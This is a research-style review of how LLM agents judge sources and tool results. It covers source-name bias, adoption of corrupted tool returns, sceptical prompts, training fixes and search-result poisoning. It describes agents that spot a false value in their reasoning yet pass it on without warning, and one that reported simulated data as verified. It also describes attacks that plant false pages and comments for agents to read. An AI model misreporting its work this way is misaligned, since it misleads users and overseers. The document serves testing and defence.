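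The researchers controlled for position by rotating every list. A list of ten results gave ten versions, each shifted by one place, so every result appeared once in every position. Suppose an Amazon shirt and a Walmart shirt both meet the same requirements. The researchers compared the version in which the Amazon shirt was third with the version in which the Walmart shirt was third. If the agent selected only the Amazon shirt, Amazon won that comparison. If it selected both or neither, it was a tie.

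A simple count of wins would be misleading because sources face different opponents. A shop that mostly competes with pages the agent never selects would win often without being especially attractive. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. It assigns each source a strength. When a source of strength w meets one of strength v, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportion

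w : v : ν√(wv)

where ν is a number, estimated from the data, that reflects how common ties are. Take invented values again: a source of strength 4 meets an average source of strength 1, and ν is 5. The proportions are 4 : 1 : 10, so the stronger source wins 4 times in 15 and loses once in 15. Its preference score is the difference, 3 in 15, or 20 percentage points.

Every model favoured some sources and avoided others in all three kinds of search. Song and colleagues examined the four most common sources in each, for 144 model-source combinations in total. The preference was statistically significant in 110 of them, with a median score of +15 points for favoured sources and −18 for avoided ones. The models largely agreed. Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia, even though the hotels compared met the same requirements. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.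 Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences.

The sources the agent avoided most included Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and Instagram. Some of this avoidance may be sensible, because a YouTube video can describe the right shirt at the right price, and so meet every requirement on the judge's list, without giving the user a way to buy it. Matching on stated requirements can't remove differences that the list leaves out.

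The researchers next tested whether a favoured source could lead the agent to choose a worse item. They compared pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met plus one more, and looked at cases where the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured source and the better one from an avoided source, the agent selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search). When the sources were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. When neither source was clearly favoured or avoided, the figure was 19%.

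An avoided source seemed to hurt an option's chances more than a favoured source helped them. A small hotel might therefore lose bookings through an agent because its listing appears on a website the agent avoids, even if its rooms suit the customer better.

### Separating the name from the item

The 68% figure doesn't prove that the names caused the choices. Items on a favoured site might have clearer descriptions, or differ in some other way that the judge's list of requirements missed. Song and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments.

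In the first test, they replayed the same search results to 11 of the models with the web addresses hidden and the source names masked in the text. When they restored both, the average score rose by 5.8 points for favoured sources and fell by 5.9 for avoided ones. In nine of the 11 models, restoring the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the increase in the gap between the two groups. A builder who removes site names from the text but leaves the address will therefore do very little to hide the source.

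The second experiment is closer to the basic test. The researchers paired items that met the same requirements, one from a favoured source and one from an avoided source, and masked any source names in the text. They showed each pair in both orders, with the original web addresses and with the addresses swapped. The model had to choose one item each time. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a product 63.5% of the time when it had a favoured shop's address and 36.5% when it had an avoided shop's address, a difference of 27 percentage points. The table gives this difference for each of a selection of models.

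| Model | Year | Products | Places to stay | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | +27.0 | +20.1 | +14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2026 | +38.5 | +13.3 | +13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | +26.5 | +11.8 | +9.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2026 | +43.7 | +8.6 | +15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | +64.7 | +14.9 | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | +43.7 | +4.1 | +11.8 |

The difference was positive for all 12 models in all three kinds of search, although three of the 36 results could be due to chance. Two of those three, Gemini's and Llama 3.1's results for places to stay, are in the table. There is no sign that the effect disappears in newer models. This experiment is the strongest evidence that the displayed source itself changes an agent's choice, because the rest of the item stayed the same.

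### Two possible causes, and their remedies

Song and colleagues propose that a model may learn a source preference as a shortcut. If the better item in its training examples usually comes from the same shop, the model can do well by looking for that shop's name instead of checking the item. In their search data, sources whose items met more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores. This fits the idea but doesn't show what was in the models' training data.

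To test the shortcut, the researchers built one into the training data for three small models. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that shows a model a better and a worse answer and makes the better one more likely. The models had to choose between two products, each labelled with an invented shop, such as Kelto or Varnis. The right answer always depended on the product, but the better product carried the Kelto label 80% of the time in one version of the data and 20% of the time in another.

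The researchers then offered the models pairs of products that met the request equally well. Before training, the models chose the target shop about half the time. They chose it in 70 to 75% of cases after training in which that shop usually had the better product, and in about 25 to 28% after training in which it usually had the worse one. When the shop had the better product in half of the training examples, the models showed no preference.

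Training on balanced data also reduced an existing preference. Before the extra training, the same three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54 to 63% of comparisons between equally good products. Afterward, they did so in 50 to 52%. A company that trains its own agent can use this remedy by checking whether one source's name accompanies most of the correct answers in its examples. The remedy is less useful to a company that rents a model and can't retrain it.

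The other proposed cause is missing information. In one case, a user asked for a shirt under $50, and neither of two listings gave a price. The agent picked the one from Walmart and cited "typical Walmart pricing" in its reasoning. To see how common this was, Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products in each pair. All five models they tested then chose the favoured shop less often, but missing prices explained a good part of the preference in some models and very little in others. The rate fell by 28.3 percentage points for Tulu 3 8B but by only 2.8 for Qwen3.5 27B, which still chose the favoured shop more than 93% of the time.

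When the price wasn't available, the researchers tried to change the model's assumptions through the prompt. Telling it that the web address had "no relation whatsoever to the product's price" made almost no difference. Telling it that the avoided shop was usually cheap lowered the favoured shop's share by 7 to 23 points. This resembles the results with news outlets and Amazon sellers, where models responded to a specific criterion but not to a request to disregard the source. However, the claim that the avoided shop is usually cheap may be false, so looking up the actual price is better whenever the agent has a tool for it.

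### When a preference is reasonable

A source preference can be good judgement if the name gives the agent relevant information that the item itself doesn't. Khan and colleagues take no position on which preferences a model should have, and Schuster and colleagues argue that no single ranking of sources is right in every context.

In the tests with fictional people, a table gave a birth date and a source, and there was no other evidence of which date was correct. Civil registries exist to record births, so favouring the registry is reasonable. Similarly, if the Walmart listing has no price and the shop really does have low prices, the shop's name is weak evidence that the shirt costs less than $50.

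Once both listings show a price of $30, the shop's reputation for low prices is no longer relevant, and an agent that still relies on it is making a mistake. But the shop's name may still be evidence about returns or the risk of counterfeits. If the agent still prefers one shop after seeing both prices, the tester should therefore investigate by adding other relevant facts and checking whether the preference disappears.

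The same reasoning applies to the 68% result. The judge counted a requirement as met only if the title or extract gave evidence for it. A hotel on Booking.com might serve breakfast even if its extract doesn't mention it, so some of the agents' apparently worse choices may have been good guesses. In other cases, the agents will have passed over a hotel that definitely served breakfast for one that didn't. In ordinary use, an agent that can open the page should check before choosing.

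Some preferences are errors under any interpretation, because the model treats the same information differently when it is reworded or repeated. Adding a second copy of one user's table reversed the models' choices, even though the copy added no evidence. Khan and colleagues found that models often attached a different level of prestige to an outlet when its age was given in years than when it was described as "established in" the corresponding year. A tester can look for such errors without deciding which sources deserve trust, by rewording or repeating a fact and checking whether the answer stays the same.

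A sensible general preference can also be wrong for a particular question. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, reversing the usual preference for newspapers over individuals. For the payments agent, a government company register is a good source for a supplier's legal name but a poor one for its bank details. The company can compare the agent's measured preferences with its inventory, question by question, and correct the agent where the two differ.

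The researchers controlled the labels in these experiments, but the name on a real letter may be forged. The payments team could test whether the agent accounts for forgery by showing it the same letter twice, once with the bank's name only in the text and once with confirmation from the company's software that the bank sent it. If the agent trusts both versions equally, a forger can gain that trust just by using the bank's name.

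## Measuring how readily the agent accepts a false tool result

Researchers usually measure source preference by giving the model two claims to choose between, but an agent at work often has only one. For example, a payments agent may look up a supplier's account number in a database and have nothing else in its context that confirms or contradicts the result. To find out how the agent behaves when that number is wrong, a tester has to supply a wrong number deliberately.

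### The corruption test

The tester chooses a task with a known answer, runs the agent with working tools and records what they return. The tester then changes only the part of the result that affects the answer and runs the task again. For the payments agent, that could mean replacing the account number in a supplier lookup while keeping the supplier's name, address and layout. If the tester also broke the layout and the agent refused to pay, the tester couldn't tell which change caused the refusal.

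The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content ends up in the agent's final answer, out of those in which it reached the agent. The rate excludes cases in which the agent never called the tool, because they don't show whether the agent would have accepted the false content.

A high adoption rate can be reasonable, because an agent that has never seen a supplier's account number has no grounds for rejecting the one in the database. Testers therefore also need the override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool. Yang and colleagues ask the model each question three times without the tool, and count the model as able to answer if it is right at least twice.

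In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model can answer 40 unaided. When the tool returns false answers, the model adopts them on 50 of the 60 questions it can't answer and on 20 of the 40 it can. Its adoption rate is 70% (70 of 100) and its override rate is 50% (20 of 40). The model had little chance of avoiding most of the 50 errors, but it would have answered the other 20 questions correctly without the tool.

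The payments team can measure an override rate on tasks a model can do without a tool, such as adding up an invoice, but not on lookups, because models don't learn suppliers' account numbers in training.

This test is still necessary for agents that score well with working tools. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which covers 15,456 test cases, found that agents with high success rates on clean tools did much worse when the testers interfered, especially by altering what the tools returned.

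### Three tools and 14 models

Yang and colleagues ran the corruption test on 14 models with three tools:

- **Web search.** The agent answered 418 factual questions and wrote its own search queries. Another model rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as former chancellor Olaf Scholz for a question about Germany's current chancellor.
- **Sub-agent.** The agent had to summarise three documents, and a sub-agent sent it five sentences on each. The researchers replaced one main claim with a false one. In one altered summary, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, used convolution instead of attention.
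- **Code executor.** The agent wrote and ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed its sign in half of the problems.

The table gives the average for each tool, along with the models that adopted false returns least and most often.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate | Lowest adoption | Highest adoption |
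|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 41.1% | GPT-5.4 nano, 83.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | Gemma 4 31B, 22.5% | Gemma 4 12B, 61.4% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | Muse Glimmer 30B, 4.9% | GPT-5.4 nano, 60.4% |

No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer almost always rejected false calculations but accepted 67.7% of false search answers, so a builder can't test an agent with one tool and assume it will behave the same way with another. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet gave the tool's false result on 49 to 60% of the problems they could solve.

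Most of the 14 models are small or open-weight, so the researchers repeated the search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using 90 of the questions. These models adopted 49 to 59% of the false answers, with override rates of 33 to 40%, so there is no sign that larger models avoid the problem. The figures are rough because each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it. Sonnet 5's true override rate, for example, could be anywhere from about 14 to 55%.

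The agents accepted implausible answers less often than plausible ones. When the search results gave the answer to a completely different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd figures 36.9% of the time. In arithmetic, they accepted 56.3% of false results with the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. Agents are therefore most likely to accept an error that looks like a correct answer, as a false account number does.

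It is reasonable for a model to defer to search results about facts that change, such as who holds an office. This explains some of the overrides, but the override rate was 53.9% even for facts that never change. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without searching, but several switched to Albert II after receiving altered results.

In one harder task, the agent answered multiple-choice questions about a long document that only the sub-agent had read. It adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time and had an override rate of 91.9%. The override rate is somewhat uncertain because a model guessing among four options has about a 16% chance of being right at least twice in three attempts. In another harder task, the agent had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation. When both tools returned false values, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20 and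 26%.

These rates measure how often the agent accepts a false result after receiving one. How often a company's agent will be wrong also depends on how often its tools fail. If 2% of searches returned a plausible false answer and the agent adopted 68% of them, about 1.4% of its answers would be wrong for this reason. The search test was also severe in one respect, because the researchers removed the correct answer from all the results. Real search results often disagree with one another, which gives an agent a better chance of noticing the problem.

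### The same content by three routes

Yang and colleagues compared tool returns with user messages and with a third route, in which they placed the content under a "Context:" heading in the prompt, much as a RAG system does. The table shows adoption rates averaged over six models.

| Content | From a tool call | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
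| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Calculation results | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The difference is large only for the calculations. The models could do this arithmetic without a tool, and they did when the number came from the user. When they had the code executor, the prompt included the instruction "use the tool to solve the problem", which may have made them less likely to rely on their own answer. A company can check whether its prompts contain similar instructions.

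The result means that if an agent gets its values from tools, a fair test should deliver false values through the tools it will use in practice, rather than paste them into the prompt.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents sometimes pass on a tool result even when their reasoning mentions that it looks wrong. Yang and colleagues read the final reasoning of six models in runs where the agent had adopted a false value. Two Qwen models, which show their reasoning in full, mentioned some conflict in 88 to 96% of these runs with the code executor, though this count includes remarks about rounding and formatting. In 64 to 73% of the runs, they stated the correct value and then gave the user the false one. GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and often none, so the study can't show whether these models detect fewer conflicts or the summaries omit them.

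Users rarely learned of these doubts. Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false value came with a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%.

Nearly every model made more tool calls when the code executor returned false results, but many still ended up accepting those results. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) likewise attributes failures with unreliable tools less to a shortage of tool calls than to missed anomalies and poor recovery.

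Agents also disregard evidence of their mistakes in other kinds of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of long tasks and found that in 68 of them (72%), the log contained evidence of the mistake before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued without changing course. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

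*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and stop or ask a question in the other, and a model passed only if it handled both correctly. The hardest of the eight categories was conflicting evidence, where models passed 28% of pairs on average. In one example, a file is marked as the 2024 version of a document that the official registry dates to 2025. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool result and went ahead.

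A payments agent that writes "this number differs from last month's" in its reasoning hasn't protected anyone if it then makes the payment. Testers should score a run by what the agent did with the false value and record any doubts it expressed separately.

### When a false return is worse than none

Comparing true and false tool results shows how much damage a false one does, but not whether the agent would have been better off without the tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, added a condition in which the tool returns no evidence. The prompt, available actions and eight-step limit stayed the same, so only the returned text differed.

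The main task used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The metric was F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. In the misleading condition, every search returned a passage from the wrong page. Both models did far worse with this persistently misleading tool than with an empty one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading evidence. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 respectively.

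The pattern also appeared in a small test outside search. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of 100 school mathematics problems with a working calculator, 52% with no feedback and 14% when the calculator returned wrong results.

Believing false evidence may account for only part of the damage. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps in the misleading condition, so it may often have kept searching until it had almost no steps left instead of answering from what it already knew. An agent with a rule to stop after several useless searches might have lost less.

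Qwen2.5-7B largely recovered when only the first search was misleading and the rest worked normally, scoring 39.1 compared with 44.8 when all the evidence was correct. When every search returned a wrong page on a related topic, it scored only 9.5. One wrong result may therefore do little harm if the agent keeps looking, but the agent has no way to recover if the tool is wrong every time. A stale supplier record causes this persistent kind of error, because repeating the lookup returns the same old number.

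### How reliable a tool has to be

Zhang and colleagues' scores make it possible to estimate how often a tool must be right before an agent gains from having it. The calculation assumes that each run is either wholly clean or wholly corrupted. Let C be the score with clean returns, N the score with no evidence, F the score with false returns and p the share of clean runs. The tool breaks even when

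pC + (1 − p)F = N

which gives

p = (N − F) / (C − F)

For Qwen2.5-7B, this is (22.3 − 4.7) / (44.8 − 4.7), or about 44%. If fewer than 44% of runs are clean, the agent would score higher with no evidence. Zhang and colleagues don't report the last column of the table, which is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Clean (C) | No evidence (N) | False (F) | Break-even share of clean runs |
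|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |

A model that can answer more questions unaided needs a more reliable tool. Llama 3.1 8B could answer almost nothing without evidence, so misleading results could hardly lower its accuracy. GPT-4o could often answer unaided, and misleading results made it get those questions wrong. A company that upgrades the model in its agent but keeps the same search tool could therefore find that the agent is now less accurate with the tool than without it.

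These percentages aren't targets for a real system. All four models date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 100 questions, against 300 for the others. Real runs also mix good and bad returns, and a run that recovers from one bad search does much better than F implies. A better tool also lowers the break-even share. With a search tool that could return the pages containing the answer, Qwen2.5-7B's clean score rose to 54.9 and its break-even share fell to about 36%.

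The calculation also treats a wrong answer and a missing answer as equally bad. Sending money to a fraudster is much worse than leaving an invoice unpaid for a day, so the payments agent needs a far more reliable source than an F1 score would suggest.

Wang and Vemuri (2026) found a similar pattern in *When the Tool Decides*, where they gave agents a graph neural network, a program that predicted a research paper's subject from the citation network around it. Agents running Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the program in 97.6 to 99.2% of cases. Among papers whose neighbours in the citation network mostly shared their subject, the program was right 71% of the time, compared with 81% for an agent that looked up the neighbours' subjects.

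Wang and Vemuri measured the accuracy lost to this deference as the amount an agent would gain by picking the best available method for each paper. In the same group of papers, the loss rose from 12 percentage points for the 3B model to 22 for the 7B model, because the larger model had better alternatives and didn't use them. However, the prompt told the agents to consult their tools, and the loss didn't rise significantly for other papers. The models are also small and from a single family.

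### Instructions to be sceptical

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. With "Compare", the agent had to check a tool result against what it already knew and the requirements of the task. With "Verify", it had to make one different check, such as a reworded search or another calculation, if a result conflicted with its knowledge. With "Disclose", it had to report conflicting evidence to the user. Each cell in the table gives accuracy when tool results were correct, followed by how often the agent adopted false ones.

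| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

The "Compare" instruction reduced adoption of false results most for search and sub-agents, but it also made agents reject correct information. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. "Verify" caused almost no such rejections, and the researchers consider it the best starting point. Its effect varied a lot between models. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of false calculations from 60.4% to 31.3%, but Qwen3-30B adopted more false sub-agent claims with it than without it.

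"Verify" had little chance of succeeding with search, because the researchers also altered the follow-up results. Asking the sub-agent again returned the same false summary. With the code executor, an agent could have exposed the fault by calculating 2 + 2, because the tool distorted every number it printed. Checking again helps only if the second answer can differ from the first, so an instruction to verify does little for an agent whose only source is the supplier database.

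Other researchers have also found that warnings have limited effects. Zhang and colleagues told agents that their tools might be unreliable, which raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared tools that report an error with tools that return a wrong value without reporting one. It found that asking for a check after each call didn't close the gap in detection between the two.

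Zhang and colleagues also had software request each search result twice and discard it unless the two versions were similar enough. With 70% of results corrupted, the check let no false result through, yet Qwen2.5-7B gained only 5.9 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.8. One reason is that rejecting a result leaves the agent with only its own knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the check raised the success rate by 27.4 points on questions the model could answer from memory, and made no clear difference on the rest. The check also accepted only 8% of results at that corruption level, although about 30% should have been correct, so it probably rejected many of the correct ones.

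A company that tells its agent to reject suspicious tool results also has to decide what the agent should do next. If the result is an account number, the model's memory is useless as a fallback, so the agent should hold the payment and ask someone in finance.

### Labels, training and steering

A tool provider could attach a reliability label to each result. Yang and colleagues added labels to false search results and told agents to consider the labels. A "Low" label reduced average adoption of the false results from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "High" label left it at 74.9%. Naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source reduced it to 71–72%. Without the instruction, no label had a statistically significant effect on average. Because agents still adopted about 70% of false results correctly labeled "Low", a company shouldn't rely on the model to act on a warning label. Having software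 block any payment that depends on a value with a low integrity label is safer.

Training produced mixed results. The researchers tried several common methods on three open-weight models, and then tested them on new search questions:

- Training on examples of good runs, some of which resisted a false return, lowered accuracy with correct returns in all three models. It also increased adoption in two of them.
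- Direct preference optimisation, which showed the models a resisting and an adopting response to the same false return, reduced adoption in all three. The largest drop was 4.7 points, in Qwen3-30B, and its accuracy with correct returns fell by 1.7 points.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers mostly preserved accuracy, but increased adoption in two of the models.

The training sets were small, with 258 example runs (all from Qwen3-30B) and 327 pairs of responses for the first two methods. A developer with more data might do better, but for now a company shouldn't assume that a little extra training will fix the problem.

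Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. Yang and colleagues first trained linear probes on that activity in runs where the agent accepted whatever the code executor returned, whether correct or false. In three models, the probes still distinguished the two almost perfectly. The researchers then calculated the average difference in activity between false and correct returns and added it to the model's activity at various strengths.

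At a low steering strength, Qwen3-30B's adoption rate fell from 58% to 45%, its accuracy with false returns rose from 23% to 29%, and it still solved every problem when the returns were correct. The same strength lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy with false returns from 17% to 7%. At the highest strength, Qwen3-30B solved only 10% of problems even with correct returns. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model through an online service normally don't have.

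### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the payments team runs 300 trials with false account numbers and the agent never pays one. That doesn't prove the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

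If the agent has no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good estimate of this limit. With 30 clean trials the limit is nearly 10%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If 500 false account numbers reached the agent in a year, a 1% failure rate would mean about five payments to the wrong account.

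A measured failure rate is less certain than many testers expect. If an agent accepts 35% of false tool results in 300 independent trials, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. If a new prompt then produces a rate of 32%, the difference may be due to chance. Running both prompts on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task makes a real difference easier to detect.

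Trials also have to be independent. Running one invoice through the agent 300 times shows little about how it handles other invoices. Yang and colleagues' sub-agent test produced more than 20,000 judgements of summaries with a replaced claim, but these covered only 45 documents, and the 95% interval for the average adoption rate runs from 31.9 to 48.5%. The search test covered 418 questions and has a much narrower interval, 65.3 to 70.7%. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually add new tasks before repeating old ones.

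The 1% limit applies only to false returns like those in the test. If the team's 300 trials all used random account numbers, they provide little evidence of how the agent would respond to a fraudster who opens an account at the supplier's own bank under a nearly identical name. The team should test such cases as a separate group, with enough trials to calculate a limit for that group.

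## Retrieved pages: how they are selected, ranked and planted

Yang and colleagues gave their agents false search results directly. Outside a test, a false page reaches an agent only if a search system picks it from many others. How these systems pick pages affects which true pages the agent misses and how easily someone can get a false one retrieved.

### From the index to the context

If the payments agent searches the company's documents for the rule on changes to bank details, it can find only documents that software has already collected into an index. Web search has the same kind of gap. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) points out that new text takes time to appear in a search index and that old pages can drop out of it.

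The software also splits documents into passages, because a whole document is often too long to compare with a query or fit in the context. OmniThink, one of the research agents in the Cornell Tech study, cuts pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. If an old policy page has "staff may accept changes by email" in one passage and "this policy ended in March" in the next, the search may return only the first.

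An embedding model then turns the query and each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the query's vector and d is the passage's. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. With invented vectors of two numbers each, a query at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.96. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. Some systems instead use BM25, an older method that scores the words a passage shares with the query, and others combine the two. Both can miss a passage that gives the right rule in unexpected terms, such as a page on "payee verification" that never mentions bank details.

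Many systems then rerank a shortlist using a slower or more detailed method. A system that needs five passages might choose them by reranking the top 15, which excludes any passage that initially ranked sixteenth or lower.

Finally, the system cuts off the list, often after five or ten results, and may also limit the total amount of text. Co-STORM, another agent in the Cornell Tech study, keeps 1,000 words per turn of its research. Many agents see only a title and a short extract for each result and must choose which pages to open. If the newer policy page ranked eleventh and was cut, the agent usually gets no sign of it.

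None of these steps checks whether a passage is true. "Call the supplier on the number on file" and "call the supplier on the number in the request" would get almost the same similarity score, although only the first protects the company. Public search engines also use a site's reputation, which helps but doesn't establish that each statement on the site is true. A false page may match a query better than a true one, because its author can write it to answer the question people are likely to ask. False passages can also be retrieved by accident, as when Google's AI Overviews advised people to add glue to pizza sauce after the search turned up an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

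### One false article in first place

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested what happens when the top search result is false. They used GPT-5 to write four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and made 43% of the websites unreliable. Because the people, laws and organisations were invented, a model couldn't answer from its training. They also dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly at least twice in four attempts without searching. Each of six models answered the remaining 587 questions ten times with normal search results and ten times with a false article at the top of the first search.

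In one example, the agent had to find the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. One false article gave $8.7 million, cited a made-up review, and claimed that the lower figure came from an early draft of the law. The agent could open any article and had up to 100 rounds of tool use.

| Model | Correct with normal results | Correct with one false article on top |
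|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

The agents hardly changed how they searched when the false article appeared in their results. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the false article and 6.45 with normal results. The models still reported high confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million. Every agent's prompt included a warning that some sources were unreliable and an instruction to compare several.

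People using the same search tool on 50 of the questions were right 98% of the time with normal results and 93% with the false article. Answering each question under both conditions may have helped them the second time, but the result still shows that the evidence was sufficient.

These numbers don't show how much of the damage came from the article's rank. The normal results didn't contain the false article, and the researchers never tried it in a lower position. They hypothesize that models give too much weight to the first result, and connect this with earlier findings that models make less use of material in the middle of a long context. The article in the example also attacked the correct answer directly, which might have persuaded a model even from tenth place. A test of rank would change only the article's position, as Song and colleagues did by rotating lists of products. The results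 are also weak evidence about current models, since the newest model tested dates from August 2025.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tests whether it matters when an agent encounters a false page. Researchers at the company, which sells AI agents, gave OpenAI's two gpt-oss models 641 difficult research questions and inserted a page supporting a wrong answer into the results of one of the first five searches. The agents gave that answer about 80% of the time, and it made little difference which search contained the page. They also searched less and reported more confidence than agents with clean results.

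The rate was much lower when the false pages were mixed with more than 100,000 clean documents. The larger model then gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Much of the protection in this second test probably came from the search system failing to return the false pages, since the agents in the first test rarely rejected them once they had them.

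### Why a filter for commands can't stop a false claim

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes attacks that mislead an agent with false, slanted or incomplete information. Unlike indirect prompt injection, these attacks contain no instructions.

Schlichtkrull compares two versions of a website that sells airline tickets for £100. In one version, the seller tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. A security filter could learn to detect this instruction. In the other, the seller promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the seller keeps that promise, the agent has found a very good deal, and if not, the user has been defrauded. An honest seller and a dishonest one could publish the same sentence, so a filter that examines only the sentence can't distinguish them.

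Blocking all persuasive text would also block honest sellers' offers, so Schlichtkrull concludes that the agent needs evidence from outside the page about both the claim and the person making it. Filters for hidden commands are still useful against prompt injection.

Some people already write false content for software to read. When scalpers were asking up to $9,000 for a graphics card, people posted fake eBay listings to trick automated buyers. The listings included a warning to keep human customers away.

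Schlichtkrull also tested 19 models on 60 invented cases, ten in each of six areas such as finance, health and charity. In each case, a research agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, included 61.7%. The models almost always included fake charities.

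The models did much better when the prompt contained a sentence refuting the document or a critical description of its source. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90% to 45% with the refutation, 25% with the description and 6.7% with both. However, every document in the test was misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The refutations were also written for the test and were always correct. Schlichtkrull notes that automated fact-checking systems get only about 60 to 65% of real claims right, and advises caution about letting agents make payments even with such checks.

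### Planted comments

An attacker doesn't need their own website, because search results already include many pages that the public can write on. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how many of these pages deep-research agents rely on when they break a question into many searches and write a report from what they find. The researchers gave three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. They counted pages on eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia.

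Different questions on a topic often brought up the same public pages. OmniThink, for instance, retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 questions. Running many searches therefore gives less variety than it seems to, and one altered page can affect the answers to a group of related questions.

To test the risk without misleading real people, the researchers changed only the search results the agent received, not the web itself. They added about 13 words recommending an invented item, such as a restaurant, to the search extract of either the one or the three public pages that came up most often. The last two columns of the table give the share of all reports that named the invented item.

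| Agent | Retrieved pages open to public editing | One page altered | Three pages altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

The study's abstract gives a higher range, 38 to 51%, for a single altered page. That range excludes runs in which the search didn't return the page, and no report from those runs named the item. Altering three pages helped mainly because the agent was more likely to retrieve at least one.

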